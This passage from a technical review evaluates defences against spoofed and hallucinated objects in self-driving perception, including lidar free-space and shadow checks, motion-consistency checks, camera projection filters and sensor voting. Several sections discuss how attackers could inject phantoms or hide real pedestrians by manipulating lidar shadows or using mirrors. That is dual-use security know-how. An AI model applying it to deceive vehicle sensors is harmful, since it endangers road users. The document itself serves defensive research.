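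The phantoms barely affected the usual benchmark score, which fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 for the eight-frame MSF in the setting where the detector accepted 54% of them. Raising the confidence threshold would remove only some phantoms, since for most detectors at least a fifth of the phantom detections had confidence above 0.7. LoGoNet also receives camera images, but it uses them to enrich the lidar features and doesn't explicitly check whether the two sensors agree.

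### How much the current frame counts

Zhang and colleagues tracked the manipulation's success rate frame by frame as it began and ended, to see how the detectors use past frames. In one removal setting, the four-frame CenterPoint lost the target in about 47% of cases when only the current frame was manipulated, and in about 90% when all four were. When the current frame was clean again but the other three were still manipulated, it lost the target in about 15% of cases. PTT's rate fell from about 85% to 10% once its current frame was clean, with 31 manipulated frames still in its history.

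The current frame therefore outweighs all the past frames together. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one manipulated frame cannot decide the outcome, but in these detectors, manipulating the current frame alone hid the vehicle almost half the time. Past frames still matter, since manipulating the three older ones as well nearly doubled the success rate. Relying on the current frame also allows fast recovery, and the detectors stopped reporting injected phantoms soon after clean frames returned. A tracker that has already confirmed a false track can keep it for much longer.

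The dominance of the current frame doesn't explain why a longer history makes phantoms more convincing. Zhang and colleagues suspect a common training method, in which engineers copy the laser points of labelled vehicles from one scene and paste them into another to give the detector more examples. The pasted vehicle may stand where a real one would be hidden, or fail to block the points behind it. A detector trained this way may learn to accept any vehicle-shaped cluster of points, even in a physically impossible place. The team did not test this directly by retraining a detector without pasted objects. The explanation also doesn't account for the gap between the temporal detectors and the others, unless the temporal ones learned more from pasting. A simpler possibility is that stacking several manipulated scans gives the phantom more points.

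The indirect evidence comes from a memory module that the team added to PHiM. It predicts which areas should contain objects, averages the prediction with the current observation and filters out data in unlikely areas before detection. In the widest removal setting, the module reduced the share of hidden vehicles from 87% to 82%. With phantoms, it raised the attack's success rate in five of six settings, by up to 6 percentage points, and lowered it slightly in the sixth. Zhang and colleagues think this supports the training explanation, because the added phantoms could not be due to errors accumulating over time. But the module makes its predictions from neighbouring sectors of the same scan, so the experiment doesn't show whether a memory of earlier scans would reject a phantom. The team also trained both versions on only a twentieth of the Waymo training data.

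All these results come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests with physical equipment to future work. The benchmark also scores each frame separately, with no tracker behind the detector, so a 54% success rate doesn't determine how many phantoms a car's tracker would confirm. If the detector reported 54% of the phantoms in every frame and the rest in none, a 3-of-5 rule would confirm 54% of them. If each phantom instead had an independent 54% chance of being detected in each frame, the rule would confirm more than 99% of them at some point during the 32 frames. For the single-frame CenterPoint, the same two assumptions give 32% and more than 70%.

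## Checking an object against geometry and light

A signpost that a detector mistakes for a car can pass every vote, because the mistake recurs in every frame. A plausibility check may still reject it by testing whether a real car could have produced the same data. Such checks look for physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian four metres tall, a car floating above the road, or a van that laser beams pass straight through. A system can run them on a single image or lidar scan.

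### Size, ground contact and overlap

An object's image shrinks in proportion to its distance, so the height of a box in pixels implies a real height:

real height = pixel height · distance / focal length

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an 85-pixel box at 20 metres implies a height of 1.7 metres, which is normal for a pedestrian. A single camera doesn't measure distance, but the system can estimate it by assuming that the object stands on a flat road:

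distance = focal length · camera height / pixels between the horizon and the bottom of the box

The table applies both formulas to four objects whose true distance is 20 metres. The camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and the rule accepts pedestrians between 0.8 and 2.1 metres tall.

| Object | Box height (pixels) | Bottom of box below horizon (pixels) | Estimated distance | Implied height | Result |
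|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 1.7 m tall | 85 | 75 | 20 m | 1.7 m | accepted |
| Life-size picture on a bus, feet 0.8 m above the road | 85 | 35 | 43 m | 3.6 m | rejected |
| Child, 1.1 m tall, lower 0.8 m behind a parked car | 15 | 35 | 43 m | 0.6 m | rejected |
| Pedestrian, camera tipped down by one degree | 85 | 58 | 26 m | 2.2 m | rejected |

The rule removes the poster, but it also removes a partly hidden child. The last row shows that when a car brakes and its nose dips, the system may delete the pedestrian the car is braking for unless it corrects for the tilt. Wider limits would help, but they would have to allow for a person lying in the road, who is only about 30 centimetres high.

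Other rules check overlap and location. One car can partly cover another in an image, but two solid objects can't occupy the same space in three dimensions. A system can use a map to catch a false detection, such as a car that appears to be inside a building, but it shouldn't delete every car outside a marked lane, because a car that has left its lane may be a hazard.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general way to write such rules. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's input and output and returns a score, which is zero if it detects no error and higher the more serious the suspected error. One assertion, "multibox", flags a frame if three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. It takes 14 lines of code, or 28 with its helper functions. The team inspected 50 random cases that multibox had flagged, and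 all 50 contained an error, though with a sample of this size the true share could be as low as about 94%. For their other assertions, which include tests over time and between sensors, the share was between 88% and 100%.

These figures don't show how many errors the assertions missed. The multibox assertion also doesn't identify which of the three boxes is wrong, and some may be duplicates around a real vehicle. It is therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to deleting detections. It has the advantage of not depending on the confidence score. Some of the errors the assertions caught had higher confidence than 94% of all boxes, so no practical threshold would have removed them.

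Retraining on flagged frames can also improve the detector. Kang and colleagues retrained a detector on 1,000 video frames with automatically corrected labels, including 750 frames chosen because a vehicle's detection flickered on and off. Mean average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9% without new human labels, although this score doesn't separate hallucinated vehicles from missed ones.

### Beams that pass through a car

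A lidar normally records where each laser beam first hits a surface. The space between the sensor and that point must be empty, and the space behind the point is out of view. A real car nearby therefore has many points on the side facing the sensor and few points behind it.

Detectors can report a car even when it has too few laser points for its distance and visibility. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, took the laser points of 100 partly hidden cars from the KITTI driving dataset and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor. A real car there would have returned about 2,000 points. Three detectors still reported a car in every case, with almost the same confidence as before. The result was the same for 100 distant cars. The detectors had learned that a few points can indicate a car, but not that this makes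 sense only if the car is far away or something blocks the view.

Adding false cars to the training scans as counterexamples helped little. Two detectors still accepted 70% and 80% of the injected cars, down from 84% and 88%, and their accuracy on the hardest real cars fell by more than 10%.

Sun and colleagues therefore built CARLO, a filter that checks each car after detection. Its free-space test divides the car's box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share that laser beams crossed:

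f = free cells / all cells

A box of 4 by 1.75 by 1.5 metres has 672 cells. If beams cross 100 of them before they hit the car, the fraction of cells crossed, f, is 0.15. If the box contains only a few scattered points and beams cross 500 cells, f is 0.74.

The laser-penetration test counts points instead of cells. It covers all the beams aimed at the box:

g = points behind the box / points in front of, inside and behind the box

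Suppose 2,000 beams point at the box. If 1,900 stop at a real car and 100 pass over its bonnet, g is 0.05. If only 150 stop inside the box and 1,850 stop behind it, g is 0.93.

The free-space test separates real cars from false ones more cleanly than the penetration test, but it takes about 100 milliseconds per car, the duration of a full scan at ten scans a second. The penetration test takes 5 milliseconds, but points from the road surface can distort its result when the detector misplaces a box. CARLO runs the penetration test first and applies the free-space test only to unclear cases. It averages 8.5 milliseconds per car, which implies that only about one car in 30 needs the slower test.

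On KITTI scans with injected cars, CARLO reduced the attack success rate from more than 95% to less than 9.5% at the largest number of points tested, and to about 5.5% on average. The remaining false cars passed because the detector had misplaced their boxes, which made f and g look normal. The team also tried an adaptive attack meant to make the detector draw a smaller box containing less free space. The attack failed because the manipulation moved all the points together and barely changed the size of the box.

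At most 0.5% of the cars that CARLO rejected were real. This share would be higher in normal traffic, where injected cars are rare or absent. If every test scan contained one injected car, 0.5% would mean about one real car lost in 200 scans, or three a minute at ten scans a second. All the real cars it rejected were at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues argue that losing them would not affect the car's immediate driving, but at 70 mph a stationary car 40 metres ahead is 1.3 seconds away.

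There is less evidence on ordinary hallucinations. CARLO removed some, such as a flower bed that a detector had reported as a car. Average precision for cars of moderate difficulty rose from 76.9% to 78.6% with the PointPillars detector, but by only 0.03 percentage points with PointRCNN.

Sun and colleagues also built a detector that learns directly how objects block the sensor's view. It first classifies the points as they appear from the sensor's position, where an object and whatever hides it are next to each other. The detector reduced the average attack success rate to 2.3%, but the PointPillars version's average precision fell to 74.1% for cars that were moderately difficult to detect.

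Both defences assume that an attacker can inject only about 200 points. Sun and colleagues estimated that a false car with around 1,500 points could become indistinguishable from a real one, and they suggested emergency braking in that case. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes equipment that can inject thousands of points. Some newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes it harder to inject a chosen shape.

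### The shadow behind an object

CARLO works less well for pedestrians. Their boxes are so small that even a few points leave little free space, and f is often zero for both real and false pedestrians. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) instead examines the area behind the object. A solid object blocks laser beams, so it should leave a shadow, a region with no points. In 120 KITTI scenes, the researchers identified a shadow for 597 of 607 objects, including 41 of 45 pedestrians. The exceptions were due to the object's surroundings, such as when a person stood directly in front of a vehicle.

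Their system, also called Shadow-Catcher, draws lines from the lidar past the outer corners of a box to find the sides of the expected shadow. Similar triangles give its length:

shadow length = distance · object height / (lidar height − object height)

With a lidar 1.73 metres above the road, a child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 10 metres casts a shadow about 17 metres long. A car 1.5 metres tall at the same distance casts a 65-metre shadow. An object taller than the lidar hides all the ground behind it, so the system needs a maximum shadow length.

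Real shadows often contain a few stray points. Shadow-Catcher ignores anything more than 20 centimetres above the ground, such as branches and signs, and gives each remaining point a weight:

weight = 0.5^((s + c) / α)

Here s rises from 0 next to the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, c rises from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the edge, and α controls how quickly the weight falls. The anomaly score is the average weight, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the system flags objects that score above 0.2. If α is 0.5, a single point close to the object (s = c = 0.1) gives a score of 0.74, while a single point near a far corner (s = c = 0.9) gives 0.02.

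Because the score is an average, one stray point in the wrong place can cause a real object to be flagged. A further step therefore groups the points into clusters and uses the clusters' number and density to distinguish a false object from a real one with a contaminated shadow. In the test data, 86% of real objects' shadows contained no clusters, compared with 4% of false objects' shadows.

Hau and colleagues injected a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist into each of 600 scenes, at a distance of 5 to 8 metres. The anomaly score was 94% accurate, flagging 94% of the false objects but also 6.9% of the real ones. At that rate, a scene with ten real objects would have at least one false alarm about half the time. The clustering step was about 96% accurate and should correct many of these mistakes. However, the team measured that accuracy on shadows in general, and the shadows of wrongly flagged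 objects are probably harder to classify.

Real objects failed the test when points from a larger object behind them fell within their shadow. False objects typically passed when they stood where the lidar had recorded no ground points in the first place.

Shadow-Catcher took an average of 3 to 6 milliseconds for a real object and 17 to 20 milliseconds for a false one. Hau and colleagues describe it as at least 2.17 times as fast as CARLO, but they compare a slow, 47-millisecond run of Shadow-Catcher with CARLO's free-space test alone. CARLO's overall average of 8.5 milliseconds is shorter than Shadow-Catcher's 20 milliseconds for a false car, although CARLO ran partly on a graphics processor.

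Attackers might exploit a filter that deletes objects by adding points to a real pedestrian's shadow, causing the system to reject the pedestrian. Hau and colleagues calculated that this would take at least 200 points if the shadow initially contained no clusters, more than their assumed attacker could add. Equipment that injects thousands of points would exceed that minimum.

Even with 200 points, the check is reliable only up to about 10 metres. A lidar that keeps one return per beam loses the real point behind every injected one. At 15 to 20 metres, a 2-by-2-metre patch of road returns only about 200 points, so an attacker could erase enough of them to create a convincing shadow.

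### A shadow without an object

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes the reverse check, which uses shadows to find real objects that the detector has missed. But a region without points doesn't prove that something is blocking the view, because some materials reflect laser light away from the sensor or absorb it.

Detectors can make the same mistake without any such check. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, laid a mirror sheet flat on a road, which left a gap in the lidar scan. PointPillars detected a nonexistent car in all 50 scans from 10 metres away and in 98% of scans from 15 metres, but in none from 5, 20 or 25 metres. In simulation, the false car appeared in nearly every scan between 11 and 21 metres. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second and scanning ten times a second would make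 about ten scans over that stretch, so the false car would easily pass a 3-of-5 rule.

The cause seems to be the training labels. KITTI's annotators marked cars even when other objects hid them completely, so 332 of the 28,242 labelled cars contain no laser points and about 10% contain ten or fewer. The attack failed against detectors trained on two datasets that label only objects with laser points. It also became much less effective when Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI in a similar way.

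The BBValidator defence counts the laser points inside each reported box, raising the bottom of the box slightly to exclude points from the road. When it raised the bottom by 5 centimetres and required at least eight points, it removed the false car from all 111 scans tested. No setting changed average precision on ordinary KITTI scans by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

The filter could still delete real cars even though that change was small. Many labelled cars have too few points to pass the filter, but the detector may rarely have found them anyway. In another test, higher minimums occasionally removed real vehicles from the lidar results, although a camera still detected them.

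A stricter rule would compare an object's number of points with the number expected at its distance. According to Hau and colleagues, a KITTI car averages 2,040 points at 5 to 10 metres, 405 at 15 to 20 metres and 51 at 40 to 45 metres. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023) compared 1,000 real cars with 1,000 forged ones and concluded that current attacks struggle to imitate the relation between distance and point density. But a real car half hidden behind a van also has too few points for its distance, and the paper cautions against using handwritten rules to filter out detections.

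### Pictures and projections

A camera can't test whether beams pass through an object, so a camera-based system needs other clues to reject a picture or projection of a pedestrian. In a demonstration on a closed road, a Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road.

GhostBusters, a filter for camera images from 2020, uses a committee of four small neural networks to recognise such projections. It was built for road signs, and each network examines a different property:

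- The light network checks the brightness of the sign, since a projected sign usually emits more light than a real one reflects.
- The surface network checks for unusual textures, such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The context network receives only the surroundings, with the sign masked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The depth network uses the apparent motion between two frames. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones as the car moves, while a projection shifts together with the wall behind it.

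Another network combines their internal features into one decision. With the threshold set so that the filter rejected no real signs in the test, it caught 99.4% of the projected ones, compared with 97.6% for a single network. Combined with seven road-sign detectors, the filter reduced the attack success rate from between 81% and 99.7% to less than 1% on average. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

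The test conditions were narrow. All the signs came from night drives, with false signs projected onto nine surfaces. The developers used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing, so the test images may show the same surfaces as the training images. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, a system with a true rejection rate of about one in 1,700 could still have rejected no real signs in the test.

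The committee also withstood eight adaptive attacks much better than any of its members alone. An attacker can choose the projected pixels but has little control over the wall, the surroundings or the apparent depth. A printed poster in daylight would be harder to recognise from its light or surface than a projection, because it doesn't glow and can be smooth. Depth should help more with pictures of people than with pictures of signs, since real signs are flat too.

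Depth is difficult to judge from a single viewpoint. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested flat images that look three-dimensional from one position. In a driving simulator, the illusion succeeded in every attempt at 7 to 8 metres in sunny and cloudy weather. The height formula can't detect a perfect illusion, because from the intended position the illusion produces the same pixels as a solid object on the road.

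### Mirrors and glass

Mirrors can produce false objects that obey the rules of geometry. A laser beam hits the mirror, continues to a real object and returns by the same route. The lidar assumes that the beam travelled in a straight line, so the distance it reports, as Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, explain, is

reported distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object

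If a mirror is 8 metres away and a parked car is 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar detects a car 12 metres away, at the position of the parked car's mirror image. The reflected car has the right size and about as many points as a real car at that distance. It also has a shadow, because the parked car blocks the reflected beams just as it would block direct ones.

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher would therefore probably accept the reflection as a real car if the mirror were large enough to show the whole car and the ground behind it. With a smaller mirror, direct beams would pass the mirror's edges and might record points where the reflected car's body or shadow should be. A map could expose a reflected car that appears inside a building, but not one on open road.

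Yahia and colleagues tested how mirrors affect a real vehicle running Autoware, the open-source driving software. The reflections caused false detections and emergency braking. A mirror can also hide a real obstacle, such as a traffic cone, by deflecting the beams that would have reached it. The team discusses thermal cameras, identifiable light pulses and comparison with other sensors as possible defences, but all have practical limits.

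Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies can also act as mirrors, so this can happen without an attacker. A beam may pass through clear glass without returning a point, and the lidar can then record free space where there is a glass wall. Beams that pass through a real car's windows increase g, the share of points behind the box, and make the car look less solid.

The mirror image of a parked car stays in the same place as the viewer moves, and disappears only when the line of sight no longer crosses the mirror. Driving closer therefore doesn't necessarily reveal that the car is a reflection.

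## Checking an object's motion

A single scan doesn't show how an object got where it is. A real car has driven there, so earlier scans should show it on the way unless something blocked the view. A false car may appear 8 metres ahead on road that was empty a tenth of a second before. Movement can also contradict an object's class, as when a "pedestrian" detected on the back of a van moves at the speed of traffic. Ordinary track confirmation can miss both problems, because a false object that is detected repeatedly gets enough votes however it arrived.

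### Objects without a history

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a check that predicts where objects should be and compares the prediction with the detector's output. A lidar detector, either PointPillars or SECOND, draws boxes around the objects in the current scan. In parallel, MotionNet, a network that predicts motion, receives only the previous 20 scans, which cover about a second of driving. It produces an overhead map of the surroundings, divided into cells, and labels each cell with what should be there now: a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian, another object or background.

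The check then lays each detected box on the map and counts the labels inside it. If the most common label differs from the detector's class, the check flags the object. If the cells are 25 centimetres wide, a car's box of 4 by 1.75 metres covers 112 of them. MotionNet labelled about 85% of the cells inside the boxes of nearby cars as vehicle, which would be 95 of the 112. A car without a history would lie mostly on background cells.

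The check has much less margin for error with pedestrians. A box of 0.75 by 0.75 metres covers nine cells, and MotionNet correctly labelled 56% of the cells in nearby pedestrians' boxes, or about five in nine. If it labelled only four correctly, background would have the majority and the check would flag a real person.

To test the prototype, the team inserted one false car about 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in each of 362 scans from nuScenes. The PointPillars detector detected 353 of the false cars, and 3D-TC2 flagged 348 of those. The SECOND detector detected 349, and 3D-TC2 flagged 343 of those. These counts give the reported detection rate of more than 98%.

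The reported recall of about 91% for cars is harder to interpret because You and colleagues give no formula for it. Recall normally means the share of false cars that the check finds, which is the same 98%, but they use the word for how well the check identifies both false and real objects. If they mean the share of all objects that the check judged correctly, the check must have flagged at least about 8% of the real ones for the overall figure to be that low.

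The reported speed of 41 scans a second is based on 19 milliseconds for MotionNet plus 5 for the comparison. PointPillars takes 16 milliseconds but runs in parallel with MotionNet, so it adds no time. The team measured the comparison time but took the networks' running times from other papers. With SECOND, which takes 50 milliseconds, the total would be 55 milliseconds, or about 18 scans a second.

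Each false object appeared in only one scan, so a tracker with a 3-of-5 rule would have withheld it from the planner anyway. The main benefit of 3D-TC2 in this test is therefore an earlier alarm. A phantom that lasts long enough for a tracker to confirm it is more dangerous, and by then it has its own history of detections. The team left such attacks to future work.

### Comparing laser points directly

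A comparison of boxes depends on how well the detector draws them. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, therefore compare the laser points themselves. Their method estimates how far each point moves from one scan to the next. It does this by adjusting a small neural network afresh for each pair of scans until the total error is as low as possible:

total error = distance error + 2 · coherence error

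The distance error adds up the squared distances between each moved point and its nearest neighbour in the next scan, in both directions. The coherence error penalises points that belong together but move differently. If fᵢ and fⱼ are the estimated movements of two points and N is the number of clustered points, then

coherence error = (1/N²) · Σ |fᵢ − fⱼ|², for all pairs in the same cluster

Without this second term, false points in the new scan distort the estimate. They have no counterparts in the old scan, so the network can lower the distance error by stretching a real car towards them. If one point on the car moves 1 metre and another moves 1.6 metres in the same direction, that pair adds 0.36 to the sum in the coherence error, so stretching the car no longer lowers the total error.

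ADoPT uses these movements to shift the points of ten earlier scans to where they should be now. It merges them with the new scan, groups neighbouring points into clusters and deletes every cluster that contains an old point. If the remaining clusters, which contain only new points, exceed a threshold, ADoPT flags the scan.

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 and with CARLO, the filter that measures free space inside a car's box. The table gives the share of scans that each check flagged.

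| Check | Clean scans | Scans with a false car | Scans with a false cyclist | Scans with a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

The detection rates for 3D-TC2 equal the original ones because the comparison used the same manipulated scans. The comparison adds a false-alarm rate of about one clean scan in five. That would fit an error rate of 8% per real object if a typical scan contained three objects, since 1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22. The 95% detection rate for false cyclists is less impressive than it looks, because the check would probably flag most real cyclists too. In the boxes of real cyclists close to the car, MotionNet labelled only about 1% of the cells as bicycle.

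CARLO did no better than chance on nuScenes, although it had stopped about 94% of injected cars on KITTI. A faulty copy of the filter probably doesn't explain the difference, because two of ADoPT's four developers had also worked on CARLO. ADoPT attributes the poor result to boxes that fit the objects badly or are false. The nuScenes lidar also has half as many beams as KITTI's, which may make free space harder to measure.

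ADoPT caught 85% of false cars made of at most 64 points and flagged 9.3% of clean scans. These results needed different clustering settings from those in the table. The team chose each setting for the best balance of detections and false alarms on one type of attack, but in traffic there is no way to know in advance which type a car will face. Running both settings at once would flag roughly 9% to 14% of clean scans.

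The method also took 2.1 seconds, during which a lidar running at ten scans a second delivers another 21 scans. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87% of the original accuracy.

Most misses occurred when the false object touched a real one, because the two then formed a single cluster that contained old points. Cho and colleagues consider these misses fairly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway, but a false car next to a parked one could extend into a free lane.

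### A "person" at 15 metres per second

PercepGuard (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023, *That Person Moves Like A Car*) tests whether an object moves in a way that fits its class. It is designed for real objects with a manipulated label, such as a van that the detector reports as a person, but it can also expose some objects that the detector hallucinated.

The system passes the sequence of boxes in a track, each described by its centre, height and width, to a recurrent neural network. The network predicts the object's class from the boxes, without using the image, and updates its estimate with every new box. If the predicted class differs from the detector's, the system raises an alarm.

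Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second and its detector reports a person 20 metres straight ahead, in a box 85 pixels high as in the earlier height example. For an object straight ahead,

object's speed = own speed + change in gap / time

The table compares four situations over 0.8 seconds.

| What is really ahead | Own speed | Gap after 0.8 s | Box height after 0.8 s | Implied speed of the "person" |
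|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van with the same speed | 15 m/s | 20 m | 85 pixels | 15 m/s |
| Pedestrian standing in the lane | 15 m/s | 8 m | 213 pixels | 0 m/s |
| Pedestrian standing in front of the waiting car | 0 m/s | 20 m | 85 pixels | 0 m/s |
| Van in crawling traffic | 0.9 m/s | 20 m | 85 pixels | 0.9 m/s |

The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second, so a "person" moving at 15 is implausible. This check needs the speed of the car carrying the camera, because the boxes alone don't reveal how fast an object is moving. If the car follows a van at 15 metres per second and the van's box has a person's shape, the boxes look the same as those of a pedestrian standing in front of the car while it waits. The check fails in crawling traffic, because a van moving at 0.9 metres per second is within the normal range of walking speeds.

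The extended version of PercepGuard gives its network the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed along with the boxes, and the network learns from examples which combinations occur instead of applying this formula. Motro and Ghosh's tracker would be misled by the movement of a poster of a pedestrian on a bus, but a check that compares the poster's speed with how fast pedestrians move can reject it once the bus picks up speed.

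The reported 99% true positives and 5% false positives come from different tests. On real driving videos, the version that uses only boxes wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary objects. It caught almost all attacks that weren't designed to evade the check, but only 86% of the strongest adaptive attacks. In a simulator, the version that adds both speeds caught 99% of adaptive attacks and wrongly flagged about 8% of ordinary objects. Adding the speeds hardly changed the false alarm rate, so in these tests they helped only against attacks.

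Detection depended most on the vehicle's own speed. When the simulated attacker could also falsify the relative speed, the detection rate fell only to 98%, because a growing or shrinking box already shows whether the distance to the object is changing. The rate fell to 85% when the attacker could falsify the vehicle's own speed instead, and to 73% when the attacker could falsify both speeds.

In road tests with a second vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at 2 mph, which is consistent with the last row of the table.

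Man and colleagues state that five frames are enough for a decision, or 0.17 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. But their driving videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered 0.8 seconds of movement. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network may not be as accurate at 30 frames a second. Its accuracy also depends on the training data. When the team trained it in the simulator and ran it on real videos, it misclassified 17% of ordinary objects.

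Something may still be in the road even when an alarm is correct. The "person" moving at 15 metres per second may be the back of a van, or a real person standing on a lorry. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that the system send the planner a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object.

### Image points and body parts

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the picture inside a box changes as it should for an object at the reported distance. It tracks distinctive points in the camera image, such as corners and edges, from frame to frame. When the vehicle moves forward, nearby points drift outwards faster than distant ones. A stationary point 100 pixels from the centre of the image moves to 111 pixels after one metre of driving if it starts 10 metres away, but only to 102 pixels if it starts 50 metres away. If another sensor reports an obstacle at 10 metres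 and the points in its box move as if they were 50 metres away, the system raises an alarm. The method can also detect that an object is missing from the detector's output, because the object's points remain in the image. It takes less than 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In the simulator tests, though, the team changed the object list inside the driving software instead of manipulating a sensor, and chose the alarm thresholds to separate the normal and attacked runs it had recorded. The method does not cover very poor visibility or large alterations to the scene.

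*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate network to find the parts of people (heads, limbs and torsos) and vehicles (bumpers, roofs and wheels), then matches them to the tracked objects. Another network checks whether the parts move together normally. This can expose the kind of tracker manipulation that Jia and colleagues tested, because the displaced box no longer matches the object's parts. VOGUES detected 96.8% of attacks on average, with 3.3% false positives. Muller and colleagues say it can't detect attacks that create an object, because a realistic picture of a pedestrian also has a head and limbs. It might still reject a shadow that a detector mistakes for a car, provided the part-finding network doesn't falsely detect wheels the way the bicycle detectors falsely detected saddles.

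Other designs combine several such clues. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) connects the objects in a scene and their relationships over time in a graph and judges them together. The paper reports that the method withstood adaptive attacks.

### Sudden real objects and consistent false ones

A child who runs out from behind a parked van has no history either. MotionNet would have predicted background at that spot, so 3D-TC2 could flag the child just when the car most needs to brake. The same can happen after a bend or the crest of a hill, where a whole area comes into view for the first time. You et al. acknowledge that the check can be wrong and advise that the car should put avoiding a collision first.

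A better test would distinguish road that was empty from road that was out of view, which the cell count in 3D-TC2 does not do. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 0.4 metres between scans a tenth of a second apart, so the first detection should lie within about half a metre of the area that the van hid. A pedestrian who first appears 3 metres from any hidden area would have had to run at 30 metres per second. The test would need an accurate record of which areas were visible in each earlier scan, and it would not catch a phantom that an attacker placed next to a parked van.

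Stationary objects have little motion to test. The signpost that Motro and Ghosh's detector mistook for a vehicle was there in every scan, so ADoPT would find old points in its cluster and delete the cluster. A phantom parked car moves through the camera image as a real one would, so PercepGuard would have no reason to flag it. PhyScout would find the signpost's image points at about the reported distance. 3D-TC2 might catch the error, because MotionNet might label the signpost as background, but a network with similar training data might also repeat the detector's mistake. The detection rates for 3D-TC2, ADoPT and PercepGuard were all measured on deliberate manipulation, so they don't show how many of these ordinary persistent false positives the checks would remove.

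An attacker can also try to keep a false object consistent from scan to scan. Cho and colleagues suggest that ADoPT could handle longer attacks by deleting the false points from each scan so that they never enter the history. This works only if ADoPT detects the false object every time. If it misses once, the false points stay in the history, and the object appears consistent in the next scan because its new points match them.

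Muller, Wang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on PercepGuard and VOGUES, call this kind of consistency "a universal defense" in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency* (2025). However, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), by another team, found that adaptive attacks on camera-based target tracking almost never set off PercepGuard and set off VOGUES only about half the time.

That result applies only partly to vehicles. The test used a drone following one chosen person, and PercepGuard received the boxes without speed data, whereas a car tracks many objects at once and knows its own speed. Xie and colleagues also had to adapt VOGUES to a single target and retrain one of its networks. The adapted version raised false alarms for a harmless everyday object in about two thirds of cases, so it may not represent the original well.

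The underlying weakness does apply to cars, since an attacker who controls the boxes can make them move plausibly. In the driving tests by Man and colleagues, PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 42% when it used only boxes and the attacker could alter more than half of the image. When it also used both speeds, and neither was falsified, it still caught 97% of such attacks in the simulator.

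## Agreement between cameras, lidar and radar

A signpost that a lidar detector mistakes for a parked car still looks like a signpost in a camera image. Comparing sensors can therefore expose a false object that recurs in every scan, as long as the second sensor doesn't make the same mistake.

### What each sensor gets wrong

A camera records colour and brightness but not distance. A lidar measures the distance to many separate points, and a radar measures an object's distance, direction and speed. According to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, radar keeps working in fog and rain but shows less detail than the other two, while cameras perform poorly in the dark.

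The sensors also tend to produce different false objects. Posters and shadows mislead cameras, while lidar has more trouble with glass. In a test in *Ghost-FWL* (2026), a detector reported 67.9% of ghost reflections as pedestrians. Removing the ghost points before detection reduced the rate to 1.34%.

Radar produces ghosts when part of its signal bounces off a wall. For example, a person may stand 10 metres from the radar, with a route via the wall that is 14 metres long. A signal that goes out via the wall and returns directly travels 24 metres, so the radar reports a second person 12 metres away, in the same direction as the real one. A signal that takes the wall route both ways produces another ghost 14 metres away, in the direction of the wall. *RISE* (2025), a paper on indoor radar, considers four such ghosts for one person and one wall. Road tunnels also produce many ghosts, according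 to *Ghost Points Matter* (2025).

Because of these differences, *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a set of sensors by the failures it covers rather than by how many it has.

### Voting between sensors

With two sensors, a system can accept an object only if both report it, or accept it if either does. With three, it can require two to agree. The table assumes that each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 5% and misses 10% of real objects, and that errors are independent.

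| Rule | False acceptance | Real objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 10% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two sensors, either suffices | 9.75% | 1% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Three sensors, all must agree | 0.01% | 27.1% |

With two sensors, requiring both to detect an object reduces false detections but increases missed objects, while accepting a detection from either sensor has the opposite effect. Requiring agreement from two out of three sensors reduces both kinds of error, but the third sensor must be able to detect objects on its own.

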